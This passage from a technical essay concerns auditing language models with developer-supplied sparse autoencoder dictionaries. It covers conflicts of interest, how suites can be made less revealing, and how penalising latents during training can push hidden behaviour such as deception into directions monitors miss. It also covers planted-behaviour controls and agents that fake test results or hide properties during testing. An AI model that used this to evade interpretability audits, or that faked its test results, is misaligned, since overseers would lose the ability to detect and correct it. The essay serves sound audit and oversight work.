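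### How much of this was due to borrowing

None of these exercises ran the same audit with both a borrowed dictionary and one trained on the audited model. DeLeeuw came closest, by training two additional SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but the main results for that model use only Gemma Scope. The evidence on whether borrowing caused the failures is therefore indirect, such as how well each dictionary matched its model.

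| Exercise | Dictionary made for | Model audited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B chat | Fine-tuned copies | Little benefit overall |
| Taylor and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B chat | Two fine-tuned copies | Suggestive latents, no agreed verdict |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuned copies | Helped, but less than writing the start of the reply |
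| Ahsan and Wallace | Gemma 2 2B and 9B base | Chat versions | Found a racial association and confirmed its effect |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues, Llama test | Llama 3.3 70B chat | The same model | Latents labelled as deception failed |

A close match between SAE and model didn't guarantee success. Ahsan and Wallace got the clearest result, with SAEs made for a different version of the model they audited. DeLeeuw and colleagues used Goodfire's SAE and labels on the model they were made for, and still couldn't control the lying. The comparison isn't fair, because race is a much more common topic in text than lying about one's role in a game. But the results still suggest that poor fit is not the only problem, and that the failed audits would not necessarily have succeeded with a newly trained SAE.

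Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word predictions with the model's own output matrix. They applied it to the same prompts at the same layer as the SAE, and it helped just as little. Because the logit lens requires no dictionary, a mismatched dictionary can't explain why it helped so little.

Using Goodfire's SAE may have weakened the results because it was available for this model only at layer 50, so Sheshadri and colleagues could not have used it at layer 40. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, read layer 40 and did better on the same 50 prompts. However, the two tools differ in too many other ways to be sure that the layer was the reason.

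Other problems would probably occur whoever trained the SAE. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, 50 latents together scored 0.80 at recovering what the model represented about its situation, while a classifier that used the whole activation scored 0.99. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for signs that Gemma 3 1B could tell a test from real use. A classifier on the activations could distinguish the two, but no single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the classifier's direction. Most of the latents that differed between the two situations responded to formatting, such as digits and capital letters. If a model spreads a concept over many latents, an auditor who searches labels for a single matching latent won't find one that captures the concept, even with a dictionary trained on the exact model being audited.

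Training one's own SAE can also go wrong. Google had published no suite for Gemma 4, so DeLeeuw trained an SAE for one of its smaller versions, which took about 35 minutes on a single graphics processor. The SAE reconstructed the model's activations well. DeLeeuw had also trained it to separate hazardous from harmless biology, but had only 22 prompts for this, and the separation collapsed partway through training.

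The labels are the part of a borrowed dictionary that most clearly failed in these audits, and the easiest part to replace. Ahsan and Wallace wrote new labels using an open model and text from the setting they were auditing. Cywiński and colleagues found that their auditor generally did better with lists of tokens than with written descriptions of latents. This is partly because of the secrets they chose, since a list of tokens can contain a secret word outright. But an auditor can compute such lists without anyone else's labels, much as Liu and Deng did.

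## What changes when the maker has an interest in the result

A developer generally hopes an audit of its model will find nothing wrong. If the developer also made the SAEs that the auditor uses, this conflict of interest matters a lot for some conclusions and hardly at all for others.

The maker's motives don't matter for a positive finding, because the auditor can confirm the finding from the model's behaviour. For example, if a latent labelled "hiding mistakes" fires just before a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, the auditor can rerun the tests.

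An auditor who finds no such latent, or one that never fires, can't run an equivalent test. The statement "we found no sign that the agent hides its mistakes" depends on the suite having a working latent for hiding mistakes, and the maker chose what the suite contains.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has some hidden behaviour X, and let $s$ be the probability that the suite would reveal X if it were there. If the suite never raises a false alarm, the probability of X after a null finding is

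$$P(X \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 10% and $s$ at 80%, a null finding lowers the probability of X to 2.2%. An auditor might think that, if X exists, there is an even chance that the developer knows about it and has kept its latent out of the release. That halves $s$ to 40%, and the same null finding lowers the probability only to 6.3%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can put a figure on $s$ for a real suite. But reasonable doubt about the developer's good faith, even without proof, is enough to make a null finding lose much of its value.

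The doubt applies mainly to behaviours the developer knows about or suspects, since a developer can't deliberately leave out the latent for a flaw it has never noticed.

Seth and Sankarapu similarly distinguish claims that a model has some capability, which behavioural tests can establish, from claims that it has no hidden objective, which those tests can't establish. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. Anyone can reproduce a null finding from a public suite by downloading the same SAEs and running the same transcripts. But the finding is still the wrong kind of evidence unless something outside the suite shows that the suite would have revealed X, and repeating the search with the same dictionary can't show that.

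### Choices that favour the developer without any forgery

A developer can make a suite less revealing without falsifying anything, because every release involves choices about what to publish, such as which layers to cover. A company that has studied its own model may know that a behaviour is easiest to read two-thirds of the way through the network, and publish an SAE only for the middle layer.

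The developer's choice of model version also affects what an audit can find. Developers teach a model most of its conduct as an assistant after pretraining, including any favouritism towards the company's own products. Dictionaries trained on the base model, which make up most of *Qwen-Scope*, are therefore poorly suited to detecting such favouritism.

Developers also choose what text to train the SAEs on, and how much. For the Qwen suite, Alibaba Cloud sampled 0.5 billion tokens from the models' pretraining data, a figure that appears in its announcement but not in the technical report. DeepMind used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE in the first Gemma Scope. A concept that comes up once in ten million tokens would appear about 50 times in Alibaba's sample and 400 to 1,600 times in DeepMind's. A developer could also leave out all agent transcripts, or publish the SAEs with vague labels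 or none.

Random variation between training runs gives the developer another opportunity to choose a favorable result. If a latent for some awkward concept appears in 90% of runs, a developer that trains ten dictionaries has a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of getting at least one without it, and can publish that one without falsifying any numbers. DeepMind made this kind of selection harder to hide in Gemma Scope 2 by publishing some extra copies that differ only in their random seed.

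All these choices have innocent explanations. Researchers often prefer to study base models, and training on fewer tokens takes less compute. An auditor can't determine the motive from the files and mostly doesn't need to, because a missing latent harms an audit equally whatever the reason. But the motive does affect which concepts are likely to be missing. If a suite lacks one concept in ten by accident, the concept an auditor cares about has a fair chance of being among the other nine. If the maker chose the gaps, that concept may be the first one left out, and the suite's average scores would look the same in both cases. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) also showed that someone can alter an SAE checkpoint while barely changing several standard quality scores.

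### When the developer trains the model on its own latents

A developer can also make a suite unreliable for measuring a model by using it to train that model. *Qwen-Scope* describes experiments in which the Qwen team used its suite in training to reduce a harmless fault, the unwanted language switching mentioned earlier.

The team first looked for latents that fire much more strongly on one language than on any other. In five models, the Chinese latent's score rose over the tokens leading up to an unwanted switch to Chinese and peaked at the switch. Subtracting that latent's direction just before the switch made the switch less likely, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect. So a rising score was a good sign that a switch was coming, and the latent's direction helped cause the switch.

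The team then fine-tuned models with an extra penalty on these latents. In simplified form, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \beta \sum_i \max(0,\; z_i - \alpha_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$ for the unwanted language, $\alpha_i$ is its usual average on text in the language the model should be using, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The model therefore pays whenever a Chinese latent scores higher than normal on, say, English text.

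The penalty reduced the share of Qwen3-1.7B responses with stray Chinese from 0.81% under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.22%. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the share fell less, from 0.96% to 0.66%. The 12 comparisons reported for these two models covered three languages and two sizes of training set, and the penalty cut the rate by more than half in ten of them.

After training that penalizes the Chinese latent's activation, the latent is a less reliable indicator than before. If it stays inactive, the model may have stopped preparing to switch to Chinese, or it may still be preparing to switch but representing this in a direction the latent doesn't detect. Either change would satisfy the penalty equally well.

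A two-dimensional example shows how a small change can stop the latent from firing. Suppose the latent's encoder row is (1, 0), so it reads only the first number, and it fires above a threshold of 0.5. Before training, the model signals "Chinese next" by adding (1, 0) to the stream, and the latent scores 1. After training, the model adds (0.4, 0.9) instead, so the latent scores 0.4 and doesn't fire. The signal is still almost as long as before, at 0.98, and later layers can learn to read it in its new direction.

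For language switching, the Qwen team could check whether the model had really changed by counting Chinese characters in its answers. The count fell, which showed that it had. Hidden goals can't be counted this way, so if a developer penalised a latent for deceiving users and an auditor later found it inactive, the auditor would have no simple way to tell whether the model was honest or its deception had moved to another direction.

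Other uses of an SAE in training do less harm. The Qwen team decided against penalising the latents behind endless repetition, because the same latents fire when a user asks the model to repeat something. Instead, the team amplified them to make the model produce repetitive answers, then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to avoid such answers. That training penalises the repetition itself and doesn't directly reward the model for keeping the latents inactive, so they should remain a better guide to repetition than if they had been penalised.

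In a further experiment, the team used SAEs to choose training data. It looked for safety-related latents that the existing training examples rarely activated and generated new examples to activate them. Training on 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 ordinary ones gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 ordinary ones. This is a sensible way to choose data, but if the SAEs have no latent for some kind of harm, the developer won't generate examples of it, and an auditor who relies on the same SAEs won't notice that the model handles it badly.

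The Qwen team started its language-switching experiments from base models and presents them as a demonstration, not as an account of how Alibaba trained its released chat models. But most of the suite's SAEs were trained on base models, and a developer could apply the same penalty at any point in the training that turns a base model into an assistant. An auditor should therefore ask the developer whether any loss, reward or choice of training data depended on SAE latents, and if so, which latents. An SAE trained on the finished model is more likely to pick up a direction that has moved.

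### Explanations from a party with opposed interests

Researchers had studied a similar conflict in an older branch of explainable AI. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that uses a machine learning model to turn down a loan application and must explain the decision to the customer. They call a setting cooperative if everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when engineers debug their own system, and adversarial if the parties' interests conflict. The customer may want to contest the refusal, so the bank would prefer an explanation that gives no grounds for doing so.

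Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. Some methods score how much each fact about the customer contributed to the decision, and others describe a change that would have reversed it, such as a higher income. On a standard credit dataset, a single model allowed more than 100 different explanations of the second kind for each person. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet the explanations differed for a case on which they agreed. Changing the reference data that some methods use for comparison can shift almost all of the measured contribution from one fact to another.

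An examiner can't call any of the bank's explanations wrong, because there is no single true account of why a complicated model reached its decision. Even full access to the code and training data wouldn't settle which explanation to prefer. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the explanations and test the system directly, for example by checking whether it treats two groups of applicants differently.

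Their experiments used tabular data about people and explanations of single decisions, so the results don't transfer directly to SAEs. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) borrow the distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings, but their main example of an adversary is a user who writes prompts that make the latents misleading. A developer with something to hide would be a different kind of adversary, who supplies the SAE but doesn't control the prompts.

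The developer is less able than the bank to influence the result, because it doesn't control how its dictionary is used. The bank produces each explanation after it knows which decision the customer wants to challenge. The developer releases one dictionary, and the auditor then chooses the transcripts, latents and tests. The auditor can also amplify a latent and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which could show that a label is overstated.

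However, the main argument still applies, because the earlier evidence from Leask and colleagues suggests that a model has no single correct dictionary, just as a loan refusal has no single correct explanation. A developer can therefore pick the dictionary that suits it and defend the choice on ordinary technical grounds.

Testing the system directly, as advised, works well for positive findings. It is less helpful for null findings about hidden behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model without it. An auditor who has the weights can still check the model independently by examining its activations with tools the developer didn't make, such as a simple classifier trained on the auditor's own examples.

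Whether a setting is adversarial depends on the question as well as the parties. If a small business wants to know why its Qwen agent gets stuck in loops, Alibaba would also like to fix the problem. If the business uses the same files to find out whether the agent steers customers towards Alibaba's own services, it can't assume that Alibaba shares its interest.

### How accountants treat a client's own records

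Financial auditors have always had to work with evidence from the company they are auditing, and they have detailed rules for it. For American public companies, the main rules are in *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The international equivalent is ISA 500, which New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) publishes in a local version as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026). These rules don't bind auditors of language models, but several have a natural counterpart in that work.

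| Rule in financial audits | Counterpart for an SAE suite |
|---|---|
| Test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produced, or its controls over that information | Test whether latents fire as their labels suggest, and whether known concepts have latents |
| If the company passes on outside information, find out where it came from and whether the company changed it | If a developer hands over a contractor's SAEs, compare them with the contractor's own copy |
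| Consider how restrictions or disclaimers affect the reliability of evidence from a third party | Take account of removed latents and terms of use |
| Assess whether the company can influence a specialist whose work it supplies | Find out who pays or owns the SAE's maker |

The rule on outside information is recent. PCAOB (2025) applies it to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

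The most useful parallel is with financial auditing, where auditors check a company's accounts for existence and completeness. Existence means that the sales in the ledger really took place, and completeness means that the ledger leaves nothing out. An auditor can check existence by picking entries from the ledger and looking for the matching deliveries. To check completeness, the auditor has to start with records outside the ledger, such as a supplier's unpaid invoice, which might reveal a debt that the company never entered.

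A null finding from an SAE is like a completeness claim in a financial audit because it implies that nothing relevant was left out, whereas a positive finding implies only that something exists. An auditor who wants to know whether a suite has a latent for faked test results should therefore start with transcripts in which a model faked its test results and see which latents fire. Searching the labels would show only what has been labeled, just as reading a company's ledger would show only the transactions it recorded.

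Both standards also contain warnings against relying on what company staff say. Under the XRB text, questioning people may reveal a misstatement but is ordinarily not enough on its own to show that there is none. By the same reasoning, a developer's assurance that its suite covers deception would not ordinarily be enough on its own. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor also can't make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type, so 50 inactive latents from one doubtful dictionary are not much better evidence than five.

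The analogy does not hold for completeness. A company's transactions in a year form a definite list, even if some are hard to find. No such list exists for the concepts in a language model, so nobody can certify a dictionary as complete. An auditor can show only that it covers particular concepts.

Financial auditors also have better access. They can test a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its records accurate. An outsider who downloads Qwen-Scope can't watch Alibaba sample the training text or see the SAEs it decided not to publish.

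Under the standards, publication helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. Guidance in the XRB text treats information as less open to influence by any one user if an outside organisation provides it free to the public. The developer under audit is not an outside organisation, so the guidance would favour Llama Scope but not Gemma Scope.

These rules may soon become stricter. In August 2026 the international board responsible for ISA 500 proposed stronger requirements for judging the relevance and reliability of evidence (IAASB, 2026). The proposal is open for comment until 15 December.

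### How independent the makers are

The least independent suites are the two Gemma Scope releases and Qwen-Scope, which developers made for their own models. The most independent SAEs, such as Llama Scope, come from people with no stake in the model. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) page lists another such set, which David Chanin released in May 2026 for a small Qwen model that Alibaba's suite doesn't cover.

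SAEs trained independently of the developer usually have drawbacks. The Llama Scope team had to guess what text Meta had used, and the listed SAE for the small Qwen model covers a single layer. A developer's suite may well contain more of the relevant latents than an outsider's. An auditor can assume that the independent SAE's gaps are less likely to coincide with whatever the developer wants to hide, but not that it is the better SAE overall.

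Between these two groups are makers with business ties to a developer. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, is the clearest case. Under the PCAOB standard, a financial auditor in a comparable position would ask whether the company could significantly affect the specialist's judgment through financial, ownership, contractual or other business relationships. An assessor that works inside a company with its permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. If Goodfire supplied an SAE for an OpenAI model and the SAE revealed nothing, a careful reader would want to know what the agreement allowed Goodfire to publish, who Goodfire's shareholders were and whether any of them developed models.

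The tie matters only for audits of OpenAI. It is no reason to doubt Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, because Meta made that model. Under the XRB's accounting guidance, an organisation can likewise count as an independent source for data it publishes to everyone and as the client's expert for work the client commissions. Anthropic's funding of Neuronpedia is similarly irrelevant to the site's labels for Gemma or Qwen, but would be worth disclosing if the site labelled a dictionary for Claude.

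Goodfire has a different interest that affects its Llama SAE. It sells interpretability services, so it benefits if its tools seem to work. That gives it a reason to overstate what the latents reveal, but no obvious reason to hide anything about Llama.

A rival developer may also favour alarming results. Anthropic competes with Meta and might not mind if its natural language autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B made Llama look bad. But an auditor can deal with this bias by testing each alarm, which takes only time. A null finding is stronger evidence when it comes from a competitor's tool than from the developer's own, provided the two tools are equally good.

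### Terms of use

Maker and auditor can also conflict over the licence. *Qwen-Scope* ends with a statement that prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also prohibits using them to generate harmful content, including violent or discriminatory content and anything contrary to "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these terms automatically loses their authorisation and bears all legal liability. The project's owner reserves the final right to interpret the terms. The same statement appears as a caution on a Qwen download page.

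Reading which latents fire on a transcript doesn't seem to fall under these terms. Amplifying or suppressing a latent might, since it interferes with the model. It is unclear whether a commercial audit or a home user's debugging counts as scientific research. Tests for bias are riskier still, because they may involve making the model produce discriminatory output, as Ahsan and Wallace did with Gemma to test the latent for African-American identity. Someone who repeated that test on a Qwen model would be relying on Alibaba, the owner of the model under audit, to accept it as research.

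Alibaba may never enforce the terms against an auditor, and much of the wording looks like a general precaution against misuse, but the terms could still deter a cautious auditor. Interventions are among the best ways to confirm a positive finding, so terms that discourage them protect the developer even if the suite itself is sound. The text of McDougall and colleagues' download page for Gemma Scope 2 explains how to choose and load the SAEs and sets no comparable conditions. An auditor who avoided certain tests because of the terms should say so in the report and list the null findings that those tests might have overturned.

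### The case for trusting a public suite anyway

Auditors can be too suspicious of developers. A company that wants to keep outsiders from looking inside its model can publish no suite, which costs nothing and attracts little criticism. Google and Alibaba spent money to make their models easier to examine. *Qwen-Scope* even suggests using its suite to look for deception and hidden objectives, although it lists this as future work and does not say that the SAEs are ready for it.

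A public suite also exists before an audit begins, so the developer can't adapt it to the auditor's question. Once people have downloaded the files, they can detect a later substitution. This protects the auditor against a developer that reacts to an investigation, but not against flaws the developer already knew about when it released the suite.

Many people use the suites, and some of them will notice errors. Users discovered the failures of Gemma Scope's "deception" latents and of its labels on hospital notes. But users are more likely to notice a faulty latent or label than a missing latent, because a missing latent produces no strange output for anyone to report.

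Concern for its reputation may also keep a maker truthful. Bordt and colleagues accept that someone who explains their decisions over a long period has a reason to be truthful, because they would lose trust if an explanation proved false, but only if the relationship continues and the other side can test the explanations. Companies that release one model after another seem to meet the first condition, though Google has so far published no suite for Gemma 4. Auditors can test the latents that are in the suite. Omissions are much harder to test, because a developer caught without a latent for some embarrassing behaviour could truthfully reply that SAEs often miss things.

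No developer is publicly known to have altered its suite, or left latents out of it, to protect a model. Goodfire's removal of latents is not an example, since Goodfire announced it and had not made the model. The lack of known cases is some reassurance about crude tampering, which other users might have spotted, but little reassurance about selective release, which would leave nothing unusual in the files.

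A developer could remove much of the remaining doubt with little effort. It could state how many SAEs it trained for each layer, how it chose which ones to publish, and whether it used any of them to train the model. It could also let an outside group choose some of the training text, so that the developer alone doesn't decide which situations the dictionary is trained on.

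## Checking a released suite without retraining it

An auditor who doubts a published suite can test it with far less compute than training another would take. The six steps below need no help from the developer, and most take a day or less on a single graphics card for one SAE on a small model. They can reveal that a dictionary is broken, badly labelled or wrong for the model, or show that it works for a particular concept, but they can't rule out that it is missing something.

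| Step | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix identities | The downloaded files | A wrong file, model version, site or scale | A flaw that was in the file from the start |
| 2. Recompute L0, FVU and delta loss | The auditor's own text | Kinds of text on which the SAE works badly | The loss of a rare concept |
| 3. Compare with random baselines | Some training, or a shuffled copy of the dictionary | Scores that a poor dictionary would also get | Which latents are sound |
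| 4. Run positive controls | Models with planted behaviours | How often the procedure finds a known behaviour | How often it would find a natural one |
| 5. Test a random sample of latents | A few hundred latents | Faults that many latents share | A handful of bad latents, or a missing one |
| 6. Keep the reconstruction out of the model | Nothing extra | What latents do in the unaltered model | Whatever the dictionary fails to capture |

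### Step 1: Match the files, the model and the site

A file hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the string. The auditor should record the hashes of the SAE and the model weights, and the exact model revision, because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. Anyone who disputes the audit can then check that they are using the same files. A matching hash shows only that two copies are identical, so it can't detect changes the developer made to the SAE before releasing it.

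It is easy to take activations from one layer too early or too late, because some SAEs read the residual stream before a block and others read it after. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) used one of each, for GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. Activations from the neighbouring layer have the right length, so the software gives no warning.

The wrong scale can cause a similar silent error. Many developers multiply the activations by a constant to standardize their size before training an SAE. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built this constant into the finished weights so that users could ignore it. If a developer hasn't done that, the auditor has to multiply the activations by the same constant. In the toy example from the first section, doubling the activation would double every pre-activation. Latent 5 would go from 0.4 to 0.8, pass the cut-off of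 0.5 and fire when it shouldn't.

To check quickly for all of these errors, the auditor can run the SAE at the documented site and at neighbouring sites, on both the base and chat models. The FVU should be lowest for the documented site and model. If it is lower elsewhere, the auditor should find out why before continuing. The test may not show whether the SAE belongs to the base or the chat model, since the FVU can be nearly the same on both.

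### Step 2: Measure the SAE on the auditor's own text

Developers compute L0, FVU and delta loss on text they chose. An auditor can recompute them with SAEBench, a free set of tests for SAEs. With the default settings, this takes about nine minutes per SAE for Gemma 2 2B on a consumer graphics card. Those defaults use web text in pieces of 128 tokens, and an agent's instructions alone are often longer than that. The auditor should add chats in the model's own format and full-length agent transcripts, preferably written after the suite's release, so that the developer can't have trained the SAEs on them.

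It helps to report the figures separately for the user's messages, the tool output and the model's own words. If the FVU is 0.2 on the model's replies and 0.5 on error logs, an average over the whole transcript would hide the difference, and the auditor would put too much trust in latents that fire on the logs.

Good figures on the right text are weak evidence of which concepts the dictionary contains. As calculated earlier, losing a rare concept altogether can change the FVU by one part in a million. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, with some directions far more common than others. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

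All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three, including JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, while TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. The test was harsh, since 20 active directions in 100 dimensions is a much denser mixture than an L0 of 100 implies in a residual stream with several thousand dimensions. But it shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well without containing most of the directions that produced them.

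### What SAEBench adds

SAEBench contains eight tests, only one of which includes delta loss, in rescaled form. Another scores automatically generated labels, and a third measures absorption using the first letters of words. Sparse probing, which Gao and colleagues used on their own SAEs, looks for the latent that best separates two groups of texts. RAVEL copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The remaining three switch latents off or force them to negative values, and check whether this removes one concept or skill without damaging others.

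Running the full set of tests on a small SAE for Gemma 2 2B takes just under two hours, plus two and a half hours of one-time preparation. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the results into one score, because different uses call for different strengths. The Matryoshka SAE design reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts much better.

The main limitation for an auditor is that the tests cover only professions, product reviews, human and programming languages, news topics, spelling, cities, Nobel laureates and hazardous biology. An SAE with no latent for deception could do well on all of them. The datasets are also public, so a developer who wanted good scores would know which concepts to keep.

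Some of the tests are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, ran the tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Chanin then calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be meaningful.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
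| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests have worse problems than noise. In some of their settings, scores fell as an SAE received more training. When Chanin ran the spurious correlation test on artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 ordinary ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The probing test with 113 datasets was the most reliable, although it was still poor at separating close variants of one design. It should be good enough for an auditor to detect an SAE that is much worse than others of its kind.

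### Step 3: Compare with random baselines

A score of 0.84 for labels means little unless the auditor knows what a bad dictionary would score. Korznikov and colleagues made deliberately bad dictionaries by training SAEs with one part kept at or near random values. In one version, the directions that the latents write stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder weights stayed random, so training could change only each latent's firing threshold and what it wrote. The table shows the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

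| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match real SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL, and 0.87 against 0.90 for labels. These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on every test. The real SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and scored significantly higher in about two-thirds of the probing and RAVEL comparisons. But the gaps are small. Chanin found that a single probing run on five datasets needs a gap of 0.035 to tell two dictionaries apart, so an auditor who ran that test once on each dictionary couldn't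 have relied on the 0.03 gap to distinguish them.

"Nearly fixed" directions can also change more during training than the term suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept at right angles to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Raising the minimum similarity to the start to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to the concept to about 0.31. This lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68, so the extra freedom explains little of the baselines' success.

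Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained ordinary SAEs on the resulting activations. Label scores for the random and trained networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. As a control, they fed the original trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and label scores fell to about chance.

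A random network's activations still carry information about which word it received, even though the network has learned no concepts. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "Tuesday" in it, which will be very easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An auditor can check for this without training anything by counting how many different tokens activate each latent in the passages collected for labelling. If most latents in a late layer respond to a single token, a high label score isn't evidence that the dictionary has captured what the model learned.

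Proper random baselines do require training. Each one took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a data-centre graphics card, so three for one site would take a day and a half. The baselines should be trained on the same text as the real SAE, which is impossible if the developer keeps that text secret. If the auditor uses other text, some of the difference in scores between the baselines and the real SAE may come from the change in text.

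Shuffling is a weaker alternative that needs no training. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the strength of every active latent but assigned it to another latent's direction, using the same random reassignment throughout. For all three SAEs they tried, this damaged the model's predictions considerably more than using the SAE unshuffled. If shuffling made no difference to a released SAE, something would be badly wrong with it. But as they point out, passing this test doesn't show that the latents are meaningful, since shuffling would also increase the damage for an SAE that nobody could interpret.

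### Step 4: Run positive controls

A positive control tests the auditor's whole procedure, including the labels, the prompts and the auditor's judgment. Someone else prepares several copies of the model, some with a planted behaviour and some fine-tuned on harmless data, and doesn't reveal which is which. The auditor then searches each copy exactly as in the real audit. The harmless copies show how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

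Auditors can test Goodfire's SAE on the 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B from AuditBench, which already have planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on Qwen3 14B, for which Adam Karvonen has published an SAE at one layer. Auditors of most other models will have to make their own test models. To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, using 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The most useful behaviour to plant is one close to the audit's question. For example, if a developer had left out the latents for favouring its own products, auditors could reveal the gap by planting that favouritism and failing to find it with the SAE.

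The results estimate $s$, the probability that the suite would reveal a behaviour if it were there, but the estimate is very uncertain with only a few controls. An auditor who finds eight planted behaviours out of ten can say with 95% confidence only that $s$ is between 44% and 97%. If the behaviour had a 10% probability before the audit, a null finding would lower that to between 0.3% and 6%. Running the search 16 times on the same model doesn't help much, because all 16 runs depend on the same planted behaviour.

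The estimate is probably also too high, because planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which simple interpretability methods revealed what some models had been fine-tuned on. In AuditBench itself, tools that read the model's internals helped with some models taught from documents but hardly at all with those taught from conversations. Auditors should therefore use models taught from conversations. They should also give a failure more weight than a success, because a procedure that can't find a planted behaviour is unlikely to find one that emerged gradually.

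To test the dictionary for one named concept, such as faking test results, the auditor can start from transcripts instead of planting anything. The auditor trains a simple classifier to distinguish a few hundred transcripts with faked results from a few hundred honest ones, first using the whole activation and then using only the best few latents. If the classifier succeeds with the whole activation but barely beats guessing with the latents, the activations contain the difference but the dictionary has no good latent for it. The two sets of transcripts have to match in subject and length, or the classifier may pick up those differences instead.

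Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made a more thorough comparison of this type using GPT-2 and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer depends on the two names and their order. They built a dictionary from examples labelled with the names and their order, then compared SAEs with it. The SAEs had understandable latents for the task but controlled the model's answers less well than the labelled dictionary did. When an activation held two relevant facts, SAEs tended to learn only the stronger one, even if the difference was slight. An SAE can therefore miss even a common concept if something stronger usually accompanies it.

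### Step 5: Test a random sample of latents

The controls cover a few chosen concepts. To judge the rest of the dictionary, the auditor can draw latents at random and test each one. If a share $p$ of the latents has some fault, the chance that $n$ draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. To keep that chance at or below $\alpha$, the auditor needs at least

$$n = \frac{\ln(\alpha)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

draws, rounded up. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05. A fault that affects 1% of latents then takes 299 draws to catch, and one that affects 0.1% takes 2,995. The table gives the chance of catching at least one faulty latent.

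| Latents drawn | Fault in 1% of latents | Fault in 0.1% of latents | One bad latent in 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | over 99.9% | 95% | 4.6% |

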